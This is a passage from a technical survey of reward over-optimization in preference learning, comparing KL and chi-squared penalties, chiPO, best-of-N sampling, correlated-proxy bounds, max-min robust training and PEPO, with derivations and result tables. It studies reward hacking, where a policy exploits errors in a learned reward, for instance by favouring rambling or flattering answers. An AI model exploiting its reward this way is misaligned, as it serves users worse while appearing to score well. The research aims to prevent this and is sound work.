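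It also rejects the careful answer, whose true lead is 0.21, and keeps the reference because no policy has a positive lower bound. By the same inequality, a policy's learned lead is at most the standard deviation of $\hat r$ under the reference times $\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi)}$. That standard deviation is only 0.10, while the standard deviation of the error in $\hat r$ is 0.18.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

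Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build this penalty into DPO, which represents a reward by the logarithm of the ratio $w$. Their method, χPO, replaces $\log w$ with $w+\log w$, which corresponds to penalizing both the chi-squared and the KL divergence from the reference.

A simpler version of their argument uses a learner that maximizes $V(\pi;\hat r)-\beta\chi^2(\pi)$ for some weight $\beta$. Adding the learned reward's error on both policies gives

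$$V(\pi_{\text{comp}};r^*)-V(\hat\pi;r^*)\ \le\ s\sqrt{\chi^2_{\text{comp}}}+\beta\chi^2_{\text{comp}}+\Big[s\sqrt{\chi^2_{\hat\pi}}-\beta\chi^2_{\hat\pi}\Big],$$

and the bracket is at most $s^2/(4\beta)$ however far the learned policy has moved. The learned policy can therefore lose at most $s^2/(4\beta)$ against the reference. With the best $\beta$ for a given comparator, the regret is at most $2s\sqrt{\chi^2_{\text{comp}}}$, which depends only on the comparator's coverage.

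The theorem of Huang and colleagues does assume realizability. It requires the policy class to contain the best regularized policy for the true reward, which in their setting is equivalent to the reward class containing the true reward. The proof uses this to show that the squared error on the data shrinks like $1/n$. Without it, the rest of the argument still holds, but the regret levels off at the order of $s\sqrt{\chi^2_{\text{comp}}}$, so the bias is still multiplied by a coverage factor. Disagreement-based regression avoids this factor when a member of the class is accurate everywhere.

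They trained a model with about a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline.

| Weight $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings, χPO and DPO perform within noise of each other. χPO is more robust to training too long or choosing too small a regularization weight $\beta$, though the same $\beta$ also keeps χPO closer to the reference policy than it keeps DPO.

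The problem is harder when no reward function generates the preferences. The natural goal is then a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. Huang and colleagues prove that data covering such a policy are not enough to learn one. Every learner, at any sample size, falls short by a constant amount on at least one of two problems, even when it knows that one of two candidate preference models is correct.

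### Where a KL penalty fails

The usual KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the ratio $w$, so it penalizes large ratios weakly. For rewards between 0 and $R$, Huang and colleagues show that the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference does. Under their combined penalty, the limit is of order $1+R/\beta$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the two limits are about 22,000 and about 11.

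In the original example, the reference policy gives a safe response with reward 0.5 half the time. Two rare responses have probability $1/(2n)$ each, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0, and all other responses have reward 0. The learned reward model swaps the rewards of the two rare responses. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$, the KL-penalized policy gives the rare response with true reward 0 about 96% of the time, and its average reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy. With the combined penalty, the policy gives that response only 0.5% of the time, and its average reward is about 0.50. The swap happens in the original example because the data often contain neither rare response, but the calculation is the same if the reward class contains only the swapped reward.

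KL and chi-squared penalties differ most when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than exponentially in $t$. Suppose a fraction $t^{-3}$ of the reference's responses have a learned reward that is too high by more than $t$. A policy can give the worst one-in-a-million responses 1% of the time, which gains at least 1 in learned reward for a KL divergence of 0.08. Moving that 1% to the worst one in a billion raises the gain to at least 10 and the KL divergence to only 0.15. As the policy moves to still rarer responses, the learned reward grows without limit and the KL divergence grows only logarithmically with it, so the gain eventually exceeds the KL penalty at any fixed weight. In the same two steps, $\chi^2$ rises from 100 to 100,000, and a chi-squared penalty soon exceeds the gain. The chi-squared penalty does require the error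 to have finite variance, as it does here.

KL is the better measure when the error has light tails. If the error is normally distributed under the reference, a standard inequality limits the overvaluation to $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-64 sampling and $s=0.05$, this bound is 0.13, compared with 0.28 for chi-squared. A KL penalty is therefore adequate if large errors are as rare as they would be under a normal distribution, but ordinary accuracy tests provide little information about such rare errors.

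### Best-of-N sampling

When scores have no ties, best-of-N sampling from the reference has $\chi^2=N^2/(2N-1)-1$, or about $N/2$, so the overvaluation is at most about $s\sqrt{N/2}$. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that growth of this order can happen, using a construction in which the regret exceeds $0.95\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{N/32}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's error. With an error of 0.05 and 64 samples, this lower bound is about 0.07, and quadrupling the number of samples doubles it.

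A system can apply a chi-squared penalty instead of picking the highest score, without any training. For a penalty of $\tfrac\beta2\chi^2(\pi)$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat r-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where the cutoff $\lambda$ makes the ratios average to 1. The system samples from the reference, rejects responses below the cutoff, and accepts others with probability proportional to how far they exceed it. No response becomes more than $1+R/\beta$ times as likely, however many samples the system draws.

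### Assuming a correlation

To use $s$, the developer must put the learned and true rewards on a common scale. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the two rewards have a correlation $\rho>0$ under the reference policy. They call it reward hacking when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

Standardize both rewards under the reference to mean 0 and variance 1, and call them $\tilde Z$ (learned) and $Z$ (true). Then $\tilde Z-\rho Z$ has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz step to it and rearranging gives

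$$\frac{V(\pi;r^*)}{\sigma^*}\ \ge\ \frac1\rho\left(\frac{V(\pi;\hat r)}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi)}\right),$$

where $\sigma^*$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the two standard deviations. Suppose $\rho=0.8$ and a policy's learned lead is 2 standard deviations. If $\chi^2=9$, its true lead is at least 0.25 standard deviations. If $\chi^2=16$, the bound is −0.5 and guarantees no improvement.

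Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every $\rho$ between 0 and 1 there are problems where some policy improves both rewards, yet the bound is never positive. In their construction, the learned reward varies partly between starting situations, which the policy cannot change. Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards removes this obstacle in the one-step case. A policy that makes each response slightly more likely in proportion to its learned reward then has a positive bound whenever the remaining correlation is positive.

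For multi-step tasks, the divergence must compare both the situations the policies reach and the actions they take. The table gives median true reward over five seeds, with the best penalty weight for each method.

| Training | Traffic control (thousands) | Glucose control (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
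| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

In RLHF, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, the chi-squared penalty's advantage over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. In glucose control, the large gain came mainly from comparing situations as well as actions, since a KL penalty that compared both reached −48.9. Choosing the best penalty weight also required the true reward, which a developer would not have.

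### The worst reward at a given correlation

The bound above need not equal the worst case over all rewards with correlation $\rho$. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find that worst case exactly and train a policy to maximize it. A short derivation starts from the fact that every standardized reward in the set has the form $\rho\tilde Z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,U$, where $U$ has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $\tilde Z$. The policy fixes the contribution of $\tilde Z$, and the least favourable $U$ points against the rest of $w-1$. With $m=V(\pi;\hat r)/\hat\sigma$, the worst-case lead is

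$$\sigma^*\Big(\rho\,m-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi)-m^2}\Big).$$

The term $-m^2$ matters in the length example, where the data projection greatly overrates a rambling answer. Suppose the reference policy gives the three answers in the same proportions as the ratings, so $\rho=0.43$. The policy with the best worst case gives the fuller answer 98% of the time and the rambling one 2%. Its ratios $w$ are a linear function of the learned reward, so every reward in the set gives it the same lead, 0.012. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees this policy a gain of only 0.006. Always giving the fuller answer would gain 0.020.

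Liu and colleagues compare their method with the earlier one in five environments. Worst-case leads are in units of $\sigma^*$, and the last three columns give true reward.

| Environment | $\rho$ | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, max-min | Reference | Earlier method | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5.3 million | −63 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
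| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | 0.9 | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomato gridworld | 0.4 | −1.5 | −1.4 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| RLHF | 0.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 |

The max-min policies achieve higher true reward than the reference in every row, but their worst-case leads over it are all negative. The reference's lead is zero by definition, so keeping it would have scored better on the method's own objective. The improvements in true reward are encouraging, but the method does not guarantee them.

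They also depend heavily on the assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues tried nine values of $\rho$ in each environment except RLHF, and in 23 of the 36 runs the max-min policy earned less true reward than the reference. With $\rho=0.1$ it did worse than the reference in all four environments. In theory a low guess should be safe, because lowering $\rho$ lowers the worst case for any policy that beats the reference on learned reward. Unless the true correlations are even lower, the likely cause is imperfect optimization or poor estimates of $w$ from the separate network that supplies them.

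A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a linear function of known features, so it relies on a reward class again. In traffic control, its lead under the worst-case linear reward was 0.20 when the evaluation used the training features. The lead fell to −0.12 when the evaluation used the true reward's features, which included one missing from training. The general max-min policy's lead stayed at −0.06.

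### Pessimistic DPO without the data distribution

The chi-squared methods need the reference's probabilities for responses, and the error $s$ must refer to that same reference. Many public preference datasets contain responses from other models, whose probabilities the developer cannot compute. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called PEPO, which splits the comparisons into disjoint parts and trains a slightly pessimistic DPO policy on each. PEPO then favours responses to which every policy assigns high probability, using the lowest of the policies' probabilities after an adjustment for each prompt.

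The proof covers the tabular setting, where every prompt and response pair has its own parameter, so the class contains every bounded reward and the realizability assumption is trivially true. It still assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses per prompt. For 1,000 prompts with 100 possible responses each, bringing the bound below 0.1 would take at least a billion comparisons, and the theorem would require 67 policies at 95% confidence. Barla and colleagues name general policy classes with an unknown data distribution as their most important open question.

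Training the policies on disjoint data reveals sampling noise, but policies from the same restricted class would still share that class's bias, as the members of a reward ensemble do.

Most experiments used two or three policies. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes over the data and then fell, while PEPO's levelled off. PEPO's best win rate was 76.1% with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model, compared with χPO's best of 70.7% and 82.8%. The responses came from many different models, so χPO's guarantee did not apply in this comparison.

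### Choosing the level

A developer can estimate $s$ or $\rho$ on the reference's own responses, which is easier than bounding an error over all possible responses. With comparisons, $s^2$ is half the mean squared error in reward differences between independent pairs of responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $\rho$ without information about the true rewards, and they suggest obtaining true rewards for a sample of responses and using the lower end of a confidence interval for the correlation. If 400 responses show a correlation of 0.80, the usual 95% interval starts at 0.76.

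This estimate can miss rare errors. In the length example, the reference gives the rambling answer once in a thousand responses, so a sample of 400 misses it with probability 67%. When it does, the learned and true rewards have a correlation of exactly 1 on the two remaining answers, so the penalty disappears and the learner always gives the rambling answer, which is 0.42 worse than the reference. On the same sample, the estimate of $s$ is 0.011 instead of 0.022, which is too small for a valid bound but large enough that the learner keeps the reference.

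Raters can also share a bias with the learned reward. If the people who supply the "true" rewards also like flattery, both estimates will look better than they should.

### Staying close when the learned reward is right

Even a correct level can prevent most improvement. In the earlier example, action A has 1% of the data and is better than action B by 0.30. Suppose the reference generated the data and the learned reward is exactly right. If the developer allows for $s=0.05$, always choosing A has a lead of 0.30 but a penalty of 0.50, because the set has to allow for all of the error being on A. The learner therefore keeps the reference, and would choose A only if the developer could justify an $s$ below 0.03.

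For language models, the penalty grows quickly with the length of the response. The ratio calculated earlier for a 100-token response was 13,800. With $s=0.05$, the penalty at that ratio is about 5.9, but the gain can be at most 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

A developer could lessen this drawback by restricting the set to functions within a small distance of some class member, but the guarantee would again depend on the class and on an assumed approximation error.
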